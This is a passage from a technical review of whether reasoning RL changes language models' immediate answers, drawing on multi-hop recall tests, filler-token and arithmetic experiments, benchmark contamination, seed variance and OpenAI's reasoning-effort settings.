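| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Its three-hop score is no better than guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Filler also improves some models' immediate answers in mathematics, but its large benefit on lookups that depend on one another is surprising because filler adds no sequential steps. Gemini 3 Pro must therefore already have had enough layers to answer many of the three-hop questions it missed without filler. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding filler.

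The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. Opus 4 scored 31% on the main set and 52% on a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 53%. Gemini's lead therefore shrank from 29 points to 1. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, though he notes that its results may also be erratic.

Two further experiments suggest that the models struggle most with chaining recalled facts. When the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop questions. On sums of two facts that could be recalled in parallel, such as the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0% when they had to name the element whose atomic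 number was the sum.

### Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning, so Greenblatt had to discourage it indirectly. He sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and wrote the opening of each reply himself. Each prompt also included 20 solved examples, which made Gemini reason much less often. He marked a reply wrong if it contained any reasoning.

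This method could bias the scores in either direction. Gemini may do worse than it could because the setup is very different from its normal use, and it loses credit for every question on which it starts to reason. But if OpenRouter sometimes failed to return the reasoning, some of Gemini's correct answers were counted as immediate even though it had reasoned first. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

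He has some evidence that Gemini did not use hidden reasoning. It scored near chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning would have made easy. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room to reason, and the scores hardly changed when he raised the limit. If hidden reasoning did bias the scores, it would matter a great deal here, because Gemini's results are the most impressive.

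### Newer models and reasoning RL

Immediate-answer accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 9.7% for GPT-4, which came out before developers widely used reasoning RL, to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after. But the two models come from different companies and differ in pretraining data, and probably in size and architecture. Any of these differences, rather than reasoning RL, could account for the gap.

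Release order is also a poor stand-in for the amount of RL. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's test. Opus 4.5 costs a third as much to use, and Greenblatt suggests it may simply be a smaller model. Missing knowledge can't explain Opus 4.5's lower score, because it knew nearly all the single facts. If Opus 4.5 had more reasoning RL, the extra training did not make up for whatever else changed. But Opus 4's lead is not evidence that RL does harm, for the same reason that Gemini's lead over GPT-4 is not evidence that it helps.

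The newest results have the same problem. In September 2026, Subramani tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. In one group of questions, the model has to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly.

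| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. These estimates are rough because each row is a single question asked 20 or 50 times. Surnames also usually have four to ten letters, so a lucky guess is fairly likely, and Astra's 20% on the longest question could come from guessing.

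Astra may also have a different architecture. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once and so gets more sequential steps per token. Raschka treats the architectural details as rumor. If Astra is a looped transformer, RL may explain little of its lead over Sol.

### The closest matched comparison

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, came closest to isolating the effect of RL on multi-fact questions. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions, one with GRPO and the others with SFT. Each question requires recalling the dates of several historical events and then sorting or comparing them. The researchers counted only the questions for which a model could reliably recall every fact, and measured how often it still answered incorrectly.

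| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wrong with two facts | Wrong with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 4.2% | 24.5% |

GRPO clearly beat SFT on the four-fact questions. The two-fact results are much less certain, because the untrained model's 12.0% is 3 errors in 25 questions.

However, none of these answers were immediate, because the prompt told the model to write one to four sentences of reasoning first. That is enough to list four dates, and GRPO may have taught the model to use those sentences better. Written reasoning made a large difference in the same paper, where Qwen3-8B corrected 70–75% of its earlier errors once its thinking mode was turned on.

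The RL-trained model may also have been trained on the test questions. Its training set had 120 questions with two or four facts, the same number as the benchmark contains at those lengths. This can't fully explain its improvement, since the SFT models were trained on the same questions and improved little or not at all. But GRPO helped less at lengths that were not in the training set, where the error rate fell from 78.9% to 59.5% with six facts and from 81.1% to 74.2% with eight.

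Yu and colleagues also credit RL for the fact that Qwen3-8B got none of the two-fact questions wrong. But Qwen trained that model by distillation, as *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) also notes, so its results are not direct evidence about RL.

### Other before-and-after evidence

No one has published scores for immediate multi-hop answers from the released model pairs that differ mostly in RL. In the nearest result for V3 and R1, Zhang and colleagues found that R1 did relatively better on deeper retrieval, but the models wrote out their paths.

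Studies of the open Olmo models offer weak, mixed evidence about the effect of RL. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) compared Olmo 3 7B after SFT, after training on preferred responses and after RL, using prompts that combined several GPQA Diamond questions. All three versions wrote less working per question as the prompts grew, but the RL version lost the least accuracy. This suggests that RL made the model better at answering with less working, though it still wrote some.

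*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed another Olmo model through 2,400 steps of RL on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%. This result comes from a single training run, and the task did not require the model to chain stored facts.

More studies compare the thinking and non-thinking modes of one model. In *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025), Qwen3's two modes did about equally well on the separate parts of a multi-hop question, but thinking mode did much better on the full question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES, a multi-hop test, by 50.3%. With minimal thinking, GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the questions, which partly explains its low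 score. Both modes come after RL, so neither study shows the effect of RL.

### How to run a matched test

Greenblatt's code is public and includes the program that generates the questions, so other researchers could run his test on a matched pair of models. V3-Base and R1-Zero are good candidates because they differ only in RL. The Olmo 3 models need much less compute to run. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 public versions with 7 billion parameters, including several trained with RL directly from the base model. Others come from just before and just after the last RL stage of Olmo's reasoning model, although that model had already learned from about 2.3 million written examples of reasoning. The paper also includes runs of the reasoning versions with an empty reasoning block, which a test of immediate answers would need.

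Both models in a pair should get the same questions and the same forced opening, with room for only a short answer. Each should run with and without solved examples. A run with filler tokens would show whether RL changed how well the models use extra positions.

The test should also include each fact as a separate question. If RL improves recall, two-hop scores can rise without the model getting better at combining facts. For example, a model that immediately recalls each fact 80% of the time will recall both facts for about 64% of two-hop questions, and at 90% this rises to about 81%. Comparing the models only on questions where both models recall all the facts would separate improvements in recall from improvements in combining facts.

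Small models may score too low for the comparison to be useful. OLMo 7B, an earlier model of the same size, answered only 13 of the 110 questions correctly in Yang and colleagues' analysis, and a model near the guessing rate has little room to get worse. Questions that use better-known facts or have a country as the bridge would help. The test also needs many questions. If only one of the two models answers correctly on 150 of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about ±2.4 percentage points.

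## Arithmetic and competition mathematics

Mathematics problems are hard to answer immediately because they usually take several dependent steps. Recent models are far better at this than older ones, but the published scores rarely compare models that differ only in reasoning RL. Many well-known test problems have also leaked into training data, so a model may score higher after reasoning RL because it remembers more answers rather than because it has become better at working them out.

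### Greenblatt's competition problems

Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025). About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, a US middle-school competition, and most of the rest come from little-known Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it immediately when the prompt stated the problem five times. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

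Each prompt contained ten solved problems and an instruction to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that a number would naturally come next. The other companies' models did not allow this, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message instead, which is a weaker constraint because the model can still begin its reply with something else.

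Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of the problems right without reasoning and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so most of its errors came from having to answer immediately. Greenblatt also generated 3,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99. Opus 4.5 answered 46.2% of these correctly.

### Filler and repeated problems

Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose to 51.0% when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and to 51.2% when he stated the problem five times. Rows of dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. The gains on arithmetic were larger. On a subset of 600 expressions, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with filler and to 59.8% when he stated the problem ten times.

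A reader suggested that the gain might come from telling the model in the prompt that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this by promising filler and then leaving it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary no-filler prompt, so the extra tokens themselves produce the gain.

Repeating a problem may also help because a model reads from left to right, so it processes the opening words before it has seen what the problem asks. In the second copy, every word can draw on the whole problem. Filler has to come after the problem for the same reason. As a comment on Redwood Research's blog points out, filler at the start of the prompt could not use information from the text after it.

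*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports no benefit from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* cites similar results. In Greenblatt's tests, the earliest model to improve measurably was Claude 3 Opus, which went from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems when they were repeated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20.9% to 26.1%. Both came out before Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.1 did not improve. The ability to use extra tokens therefore does not seem to depend on training for long written reasoning.

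Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% on arithmetic, 68.3% when the problem was repeated, and 31.8% when filler was added. The drop with filler looks like a format effect. The filler may have prompted the model to start reasoning, and those replies would have received no credit.

### Scores of the open-weight and OpenAI models

Greenblatt tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, and six from OpenAI. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with Opus 4.5 for comparison.

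| Model | Competition, stated once | Competition, stated five times | Arithmetic, stated once | Arithmetic, stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
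| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

No two of these models are known to form a matched pair. Greenblatt tested DeepSeek-V3, but not R1 or the base model that V3 and R1 share. A matched pair for Qwen3-235B-A22B would require a version from before its reasoning RL. The OpenAI models are successive products, and Greenblatt does not identify any two that share a base model.

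The two open-weight models did about as well as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on arithmetic but scored 7 to 11 points higher on competition problems. Memorization could explain part of this lead, since some of the competition problems may have appeared in training data, while the arithmetic problems were freshly generated. More training on mathematics could also explain part of it. The models may also have included some working in their replies, since Greenblatt could not write the opening of those replies for them.

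The closest before-and-after comparison among the Claude models is between the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score rose from 21.2% to 23.3%, a difference of 19 problems. Even if that gain is real, the post doesn't show that the two models share a base model or that RL is the main difference between them.

### How contamination can look like improvement

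Greenblatt built his own problem set because he concluded that the public ones were strongly contaminated, meaning that a model had seen the problems with their answers during training. On MATH and on past AIME and AMC problems, Opus 4.5 gave the right answer immediately 80–90% of the time, and its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model that works problems out should do worse on harder ones, but a long derivation does not make a memorized answer harder to recall.

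On his own set, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. He suspects that most of these problems are also in the pretraining data, but usually without the answer nearby. He does not publish the set, to keep it from leaking further.

Suppose a test has 100 problems and 40 of them have leaked. The following invented scores show how a model could appear to improve after RL.

| | Before RL | After RL |
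|---|---|---|
| Right, of 40 leaked problems | 20 | 32 |
| Right, of 60 new problems | 9 | 9 |
| Total score | 29% | 41% |

The score rises by 12 points even though the model is no better at new problems. This has several possible causes. A newer model's pretraining data may contain more copies of old competition problems, which would distort a comparison between model generations but not one between models with the same base. The RL questions may include test problems, so that the model learns their answers along with the reasoning. RL may also make a model more likely to retrieve answers it memorized during pretraining, which would affect even a perfectly matched pair.

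### Leaked problems in Qwen2.5

Many of the open RL experiments start from Qwen2.5, so contamination in its training data matters a great deal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the beginning of each problem. Given a MATH-500 problem cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and then solved it correctly.

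The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. Wu and colleagues found similar memorization in Qwen3.

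Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards still raised its MATH-500 score, while the same procedure did little for Llama or made it worse. Part of the rise came from format. The base model scored much lower with Qwen's chat template than without it, and much of the apparent gain from RL only brought it back to its score without the template.

To avoid the leaked problems, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 of each length for training and 300 for validation. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Correct rewards can therefore teach a model something beyond recall. But the prompt told the models to work step by step, so the experiment doesn't show whether their immediate answers to arithmetic problems also improved.

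### Memorized answers after RL

The closest thing to a direct before-and-after measurement comes from Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 150 steps of RL that rewarded incorrect answers, and calculated the perplexity of the correct answer at four points. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

PPL(Y | X) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | X, y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

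Here X is the problem and Y is the answer, which has T tokens. If the answer is one token, the perplexity is 4 when the model gives it a probability of 25%, and 2 when the probability is 50%. The formula includes no working between the problem and the answer, so if Y contains only the final result, a lower perplexity means the model is more likely to give the correct answer immediately.

On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell during training, even though the rewards favored wrong answers. The perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. On LiveMathBench, where the model had no answers to remember, perplexity stayed high. Perplexity rose for Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the tests.

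Yan and colleagues also tried to suppress the recall. They trained a simple classifier to detect signs of memorization in the model's activations, and weakened 50 neurons in one layer whenever the classifier detected any. The model then failed 19 of 128 MATH-500 problems that it had solved only after RL. The classifier never detected memorization on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025, so those scores stayed the same.

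RL can thus make memorized answers more likely without making the model better at mathematics. But this training was unusual, because ordinary reasoning RL rewards correct answers. Lower perplexity also does not guarantee higher accuracy, because if an answer's probability rises from 1% to 3%, the model will probably still give a different one.

### Reasoning before the first token

Hagendorff and Fabi designed a benchmark in which a model answers by choosing which language to reply in. A prompt might tell the model to respond to an unrelated task in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to compare the sums before it writes its first word. The benchmark has 4,000 items in eight categories, including arithmetic, logic and the timing of events. The correct language is never English, and replies could be at most ten tokens.

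GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, with about 75%, followed by Grok-2 with 67.2% and Llama 3.1 405B with 65.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7% and Llama 4 Scout 11.5%. Guessing between two languages would give about 50%, so these low scores suggest that the weaker models mostly stayed in English, whatever the answer was.

The researchers also ran 800 items in which English was the correct language, and the models averaged 86.5%, so they were not switching language at every prompt. But a model that always replied in English would score 100% on this version and 0% on the main one, so a low score on the main version may reflect a tendency to stay in English rather than an inability to reason.

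In a harder arithmetic test, the models judged whether a stated sum was correct as the numbers grew larger. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% accuracy and declined little, while Qwen2.5-72B fell by 65.9 points. The incorrect sums were off by about 20%, so a rough estimate was enough to reject them.

The study excluded reasoning models because some hide their reasoning and others tend to reason in English, which could affect the language of the reply. Its nearest comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has an optional reasoning mode and scored 54.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 61.4%. Reasoning training may not explain the drop, since Llama 3.3 70B scored 7.4 points below Llama 3.1 70B, and neither of those is a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Greenblatt's problems.

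### Accuracy with none of the reasoning shown

Ballon and colleagues forced reasoning models to answer immediately on science and general knowledge questions, as well as some mathematics. The models scored 30.8–42.3% on GPQA Diamond. If they guessed among the four options whenever they could not work out the answer, they worked out only about 8–23% of the questions.

The researchers also supplied the reasoning in 10% increments and forced an answer after each one. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the reasoning, so a model that answers immediately misses the part that helps most.

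On 7% to 11% of the GPQA Diamond questions, the model's immediate answer was right but its answer after full reasoning was wrong. Some of these immediate answers must have been lucky guesses. Still, the questions a model answers correctly at once are not simply a subset of those it answers correctly after reasoning, so its gains with written reasoning are a poor guide to how its immediate answers have changed. All five models had already learned to reason at length, and the study includes no earlier versions of them.

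### First answers inside the reasoning

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains from RL come almost entirely from the model's first answer, meaning the first candidate answer in its written reasoning rather than an answer given immediately. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it or try another approach, so the researchers used a language model to find every line that contained a candidate answer.

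They compared two models before and after RL, averaging the scores over five sets of competition problems.

| Model after RL | Starting model | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain from later checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | MiroMind-M1-SFT-7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

These are true matched pairs, but the first answer is not immediate because it follows a lot of written working. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it had already written an average of 13,517 tokens on AIME 2024 problems and 2,912 on the easier MATH-500. The NoThinking replies that Ma and colleagues studied also include written working before the answer.

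The result shows that RL made the models better at reaching a correct answer through written steps, rather than at correcting a wrong one. A model could improve in this way by choosing better steps, without any change in what it can compute before it starts writing. Both pairs would be suitable for testing immediate answers if the problems were new.

### How large a difference must be

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. Models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, controlled by a number called a seed, so the same model can score quite differently between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics sets and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. In their main results, most AIME deviations are between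 3 and 7 points.

If each model's scores have a standard deviation of s and each model runs n times, the difference between their averages has to exceed about 1.96 × s × √(2/n) to be unlikely to come from the seeds alone. With a standard deviation of 5 points, this gives:

| Runs of each model | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points |
| 64 | 1.7 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. Averaging does not remove all the noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three different seeds, even though each score was an average of eight attempts. Changing the hardware can also shift a score by up to 8 points.

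The following results from Hochlehnert and colleagues, each an average over ten runs, show what RL did to answers with written reasoning.

| Starting model and RL version | AIME 2024, before / after | AIME 2025, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR | 28.7 / 37.0 | 22.3 / 30.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Light-R1 | 52.3 / 53.0 | 39.0 / 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LIMR | 20.7 / 30.7 | 8.7 / 7.8 |
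| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Oat-Zero | 20.7 / 28.0 | 8.7 / 8.8 |

Light-R1's gains were well within the noise, while DeepScaleR improved clearly on both tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on AIME 2024, a pattern Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The pattern also matches Wu and colleagues' finding that the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete a fifth of the AIME 2024 problems when given the first 60% of each, but none of the 2025 problems. A gain in immediate-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 alone would be just as doubtful.

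Immediate answers need a separate margin of error. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the seed makes no difference, but 30 problems are still too few to represent competition mathematics. Greenblatt's 907 problems are a much better sample. On those problems, GPT-4.1's gain of 2.2 points from repeats was statistically significant (p = 0.017) because he compared the same model on the same problems. Two different models agree on fewer problems, so a difference between them may have to reach about 4 points to be significant.

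Chance also affects training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The weakest model left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so much of the gap may be due to formatting. One model from before RL and one from after could also differ by several points by chance, even if a second training run would have shown no change.

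## OpenAI models at their lowest reasoning settings

OpenAI offers non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and reasoning models whose hidden reasoning developers can turn down or sometimes off. Published scores for the two kinds are weak evidence of how reasoning RL affects immediate answers, because nearly all come from tests that let a model write out its working in the reply, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how its models are related.

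### What "minimal" and "none" do

Developers can set the reasoning effort for each question they send to these reasoning models. OpenAI describes this setting as guidance on how much to think. The possible values are "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max", and each model accepts only some of them. Developers pay for the reasoning tokens and can see how many the model used, but they cannot read them.

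OpenAI introduced the "minimal" setting with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), it minimizes reasoning so that the model answers quickly, without "extensive" reasoning first. The model can therefore still do some hidden reasoning. OpenAI added "none" with GPT-5.1 in November. According to the *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), "none", unlike "minimal", forces the model never to use reasoning tokens.

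The token counts may not be exact. In *Announcing GPT-5.1 in the API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5's minimal reasoning is counted in units of 64 tokens. If the count rounds down, a reported zero could mean as many as 63 tokens, enough for the pencil problem. The same user capped a GPT-5.1 reply at 60 tokens, received no text and found all 60 billed as reasoning. The user wondered whether the "none" setting only hides the reasoning, but OpenAI's software may instead label undelivered text as reasoning.

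### Models that accept "none"

| Models | Is "none" available? |
|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | No |
| GPT-5 | No, "minimal" is the lowest setting |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No, "low" is the lowest setting |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, and neither is "minimal" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, no model before GPT-5.1 supports the reasoning setting "none". GPT-5.1 uses this setting by default. GPT-6 Astra returns an error if a developer requests it, so researchers can no longer turn off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's strongest models.

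Subramani's multi-hop test of GPT-6 Astra relied on OpenAI's interface reporting zero reasoning tokens for every reply as evidence that the model answered without reasoning. Those counts are plausible, because the models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, but they are weaker evidence than a setting that disables reasoning would be.

### Working in the visible reply

Like models in other non-thinking modes, a model set to "none" can still work through a problem in its reply, and OpenAI sometimes recommends this. The GPT-5.1 guide suggests telling the model to "plan extensively" before each function call (a request to outside software) and to reflect on the results.

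To get immediate answers, a researcher would have to combine the "none" reasoning setting with a request for only the answer and a low token limit. The limit covers both hidden and visible tokens. If a model uses all of it on reasoning, the response is incomplete and may contain no text, so the attempt counts as invalid.

Some newer features make immediate-answer accuracy harder to measure. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can write visible text before and between stretches of hidden reasoning, so at settings above "none" the order of the visible text does not show whether the model reasoned before answering. GPT-5.6 by default reuses available reasoning from earlier in a conversation, so each test question needs a new conversation. GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode that does more work on each answer, which developers set separately from reasoning effort.

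### Scores on general tests

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) compares GPT-5 at all four effort settings. The company's index combines eight tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, AIME, programming problems and questions about long documents.

| GPT-5 effort | Index score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 44 |
| Low | 64 |
| Medium | 67 |
| High | 68 |

GPT-4.1 scored close to GPT-5 at minimal effort. Both models could write out their working in their replies, and GPT-5 could also have reasoned a little in hidden tokens. GPT-5's score rose 24 points from the lowest setting to the highest, and 20 of those points came between "minimal" and "low", so a little hidden reasoning on some questions could have raised its "minimal" score noticeably.

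At minimal effort, GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4.1 on the whole index but used substantially fewer tokens, 3.5 million compared with 82 million for GPT-5 at high effort. It might need less written working, which would be an encouraging sign for its immediate answers, or it might just write shorter explanations. The combined score could also hide opposite changes, such as better instruction following and worse mathematics.

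OpenAI's launch pages mostly give scores at high reasoning effort. The GPT-5 page also includes scores for GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning but could write out its solutions.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.4% | 94.6% |
| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | 28.9% | 93.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions | 5.4% | 24.8% |

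GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, scored 46.4% on AIME, but it almost certainly wrote out its working rather than answering immediately. When Greenblatt asked it for immediate answers, it solved only about a fifth of a much easier set of competition problems.

### OpenAI's tests at "none"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* includes a table of two tests run without reasoning. One is τ2-bench Telecom, in which a model uses software tools to help a simulated customer. GPT-4.1 scored 43.6%, GPT-5.2 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.3%. The two newer models reached almost 99% with reasoning on.

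The model did not have to give any of these answers immediately, because it can write plans in its messages and read the result of each action before choosing the next. The test setup may also matter a great deal, since the GPT-5 launch page gives GPT-4.1 only 34.0% on the same benchmark, 9.6 points lower. OpenAI has adjusted the prompt for this benchmark before. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) mentions giving GPT-5.1 a short extra prompt to improve its performance.

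The other test, OmniDocBench, measures how accurately a model reads documents. The error fell from 0.140 for GPT-5.2 to 0.109 for GPT-5.4, where zero is a perfect match. Replies are mostly transcription, so step-by-step working is unlikely to affect the score much, but the test provides little evidence about recall or mathematics.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.1 set to "none" codes, follows instructions and uses search tools better than GPT-5 set to "minimal", but it gives no benchmark scores for this comparison. The only figure comes from a customer, Sierra, which found a 20% improvement in fast tool calling. At either setting, the models could still write out working in their replies.

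### Results that require an immediate answer

Few tests of OpenAI models require an immediate answer. Three that do are Hagendorff and Fabi's language-choice test and Greenblatt's studies of multi-hop questions and competition mathematics problems. In the mathematics study, GPT-5.1 did about as well as GPT-4.1.

GPT-5.1's near tie with GPT-4.1 resembles the result from Artificial Analysis, although this test was much stricter. It suggests that OpenAI's immediate answers in mathematics did not improve much between those two releases, but it does not show what reasoning RL contributed.

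### What a tie with GPT-4.1 can show about RL

To infer from GPT-5's score at minimal effort that reasoning RL leaves immediate answers unchanged, one must assume that the index measures immediate answers and that the two models share a base model, learned from similar supervised data, and differ mainly in RL. One must also assume that the model behind the "minimal" setting is the one that went through reasoning RL. If GPT-5 had scored ten points higher or lower, attributing the gain or loss to RL would have required the same assumptions.

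OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 share a base model. The training section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does not name one. The card presents GPT-5's main reasoning model as the successor to o3, not GPT-4.1, and a successor may use a different base model. If GPT-5 has a better base model, that could hide a loss of immediate-answer accuracy from later training, as it could with Qwen3.

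GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI lists as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, scored 71.2% on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's comparison includes no score for GPT-5 nano at "minimal" effort, so the gain may not reflect better immediate answers.

According to OpenAI's model pages, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same knowledge cutoff, September 30, 2024. This is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't prove it. Both are reasoning models, so even if they share a base model, comparing them would not give a score from before reasoning RL.

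OpenAI describes its training data only as public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. This is too general to tell whether GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 learned from similar example responses. The system card also describes training to reduce flattery, make refusals more helpful and encourage the model to admit when it cannot do a task, any of which could affect a short answer.

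There is better evidence that one model serves all of GPT-5's effort settings. OpenAI says that the GPT-5 in its developer interface is the reasoning model behind ChatGPT's maximum performance, and that GPT-5 at "minimal" is different from ChatGPT's non-reasoning model. A researcher who tests ChatGPT's fast answers may therefore be testing a different model from the one in the developer interface.

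Even if the effort settings share the same weights, OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 specifically to answer well at minimal effort, perhaps with RL. Its score at that setting would then partly reflect practice with short reasoning, so it would not isolate the effect of training on long reasoning on its answers.

### SimpleQA and the willingness to guess

OpenAI's factual scores need separate treatment because a model can decline to answer. The GPT-5 system card gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA, without web access. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, the questions not counted in either figure were left unanswered. The last column below shows correct answers as a share of attempted ones.

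| Model | Reasons first? | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 96% | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main, ChatGPT's fast model | No | 93% | 46% | 47% | 49% |
| o3 | Yes | 100% | 54% | 46% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 95% | 55% | 40% | 58% |
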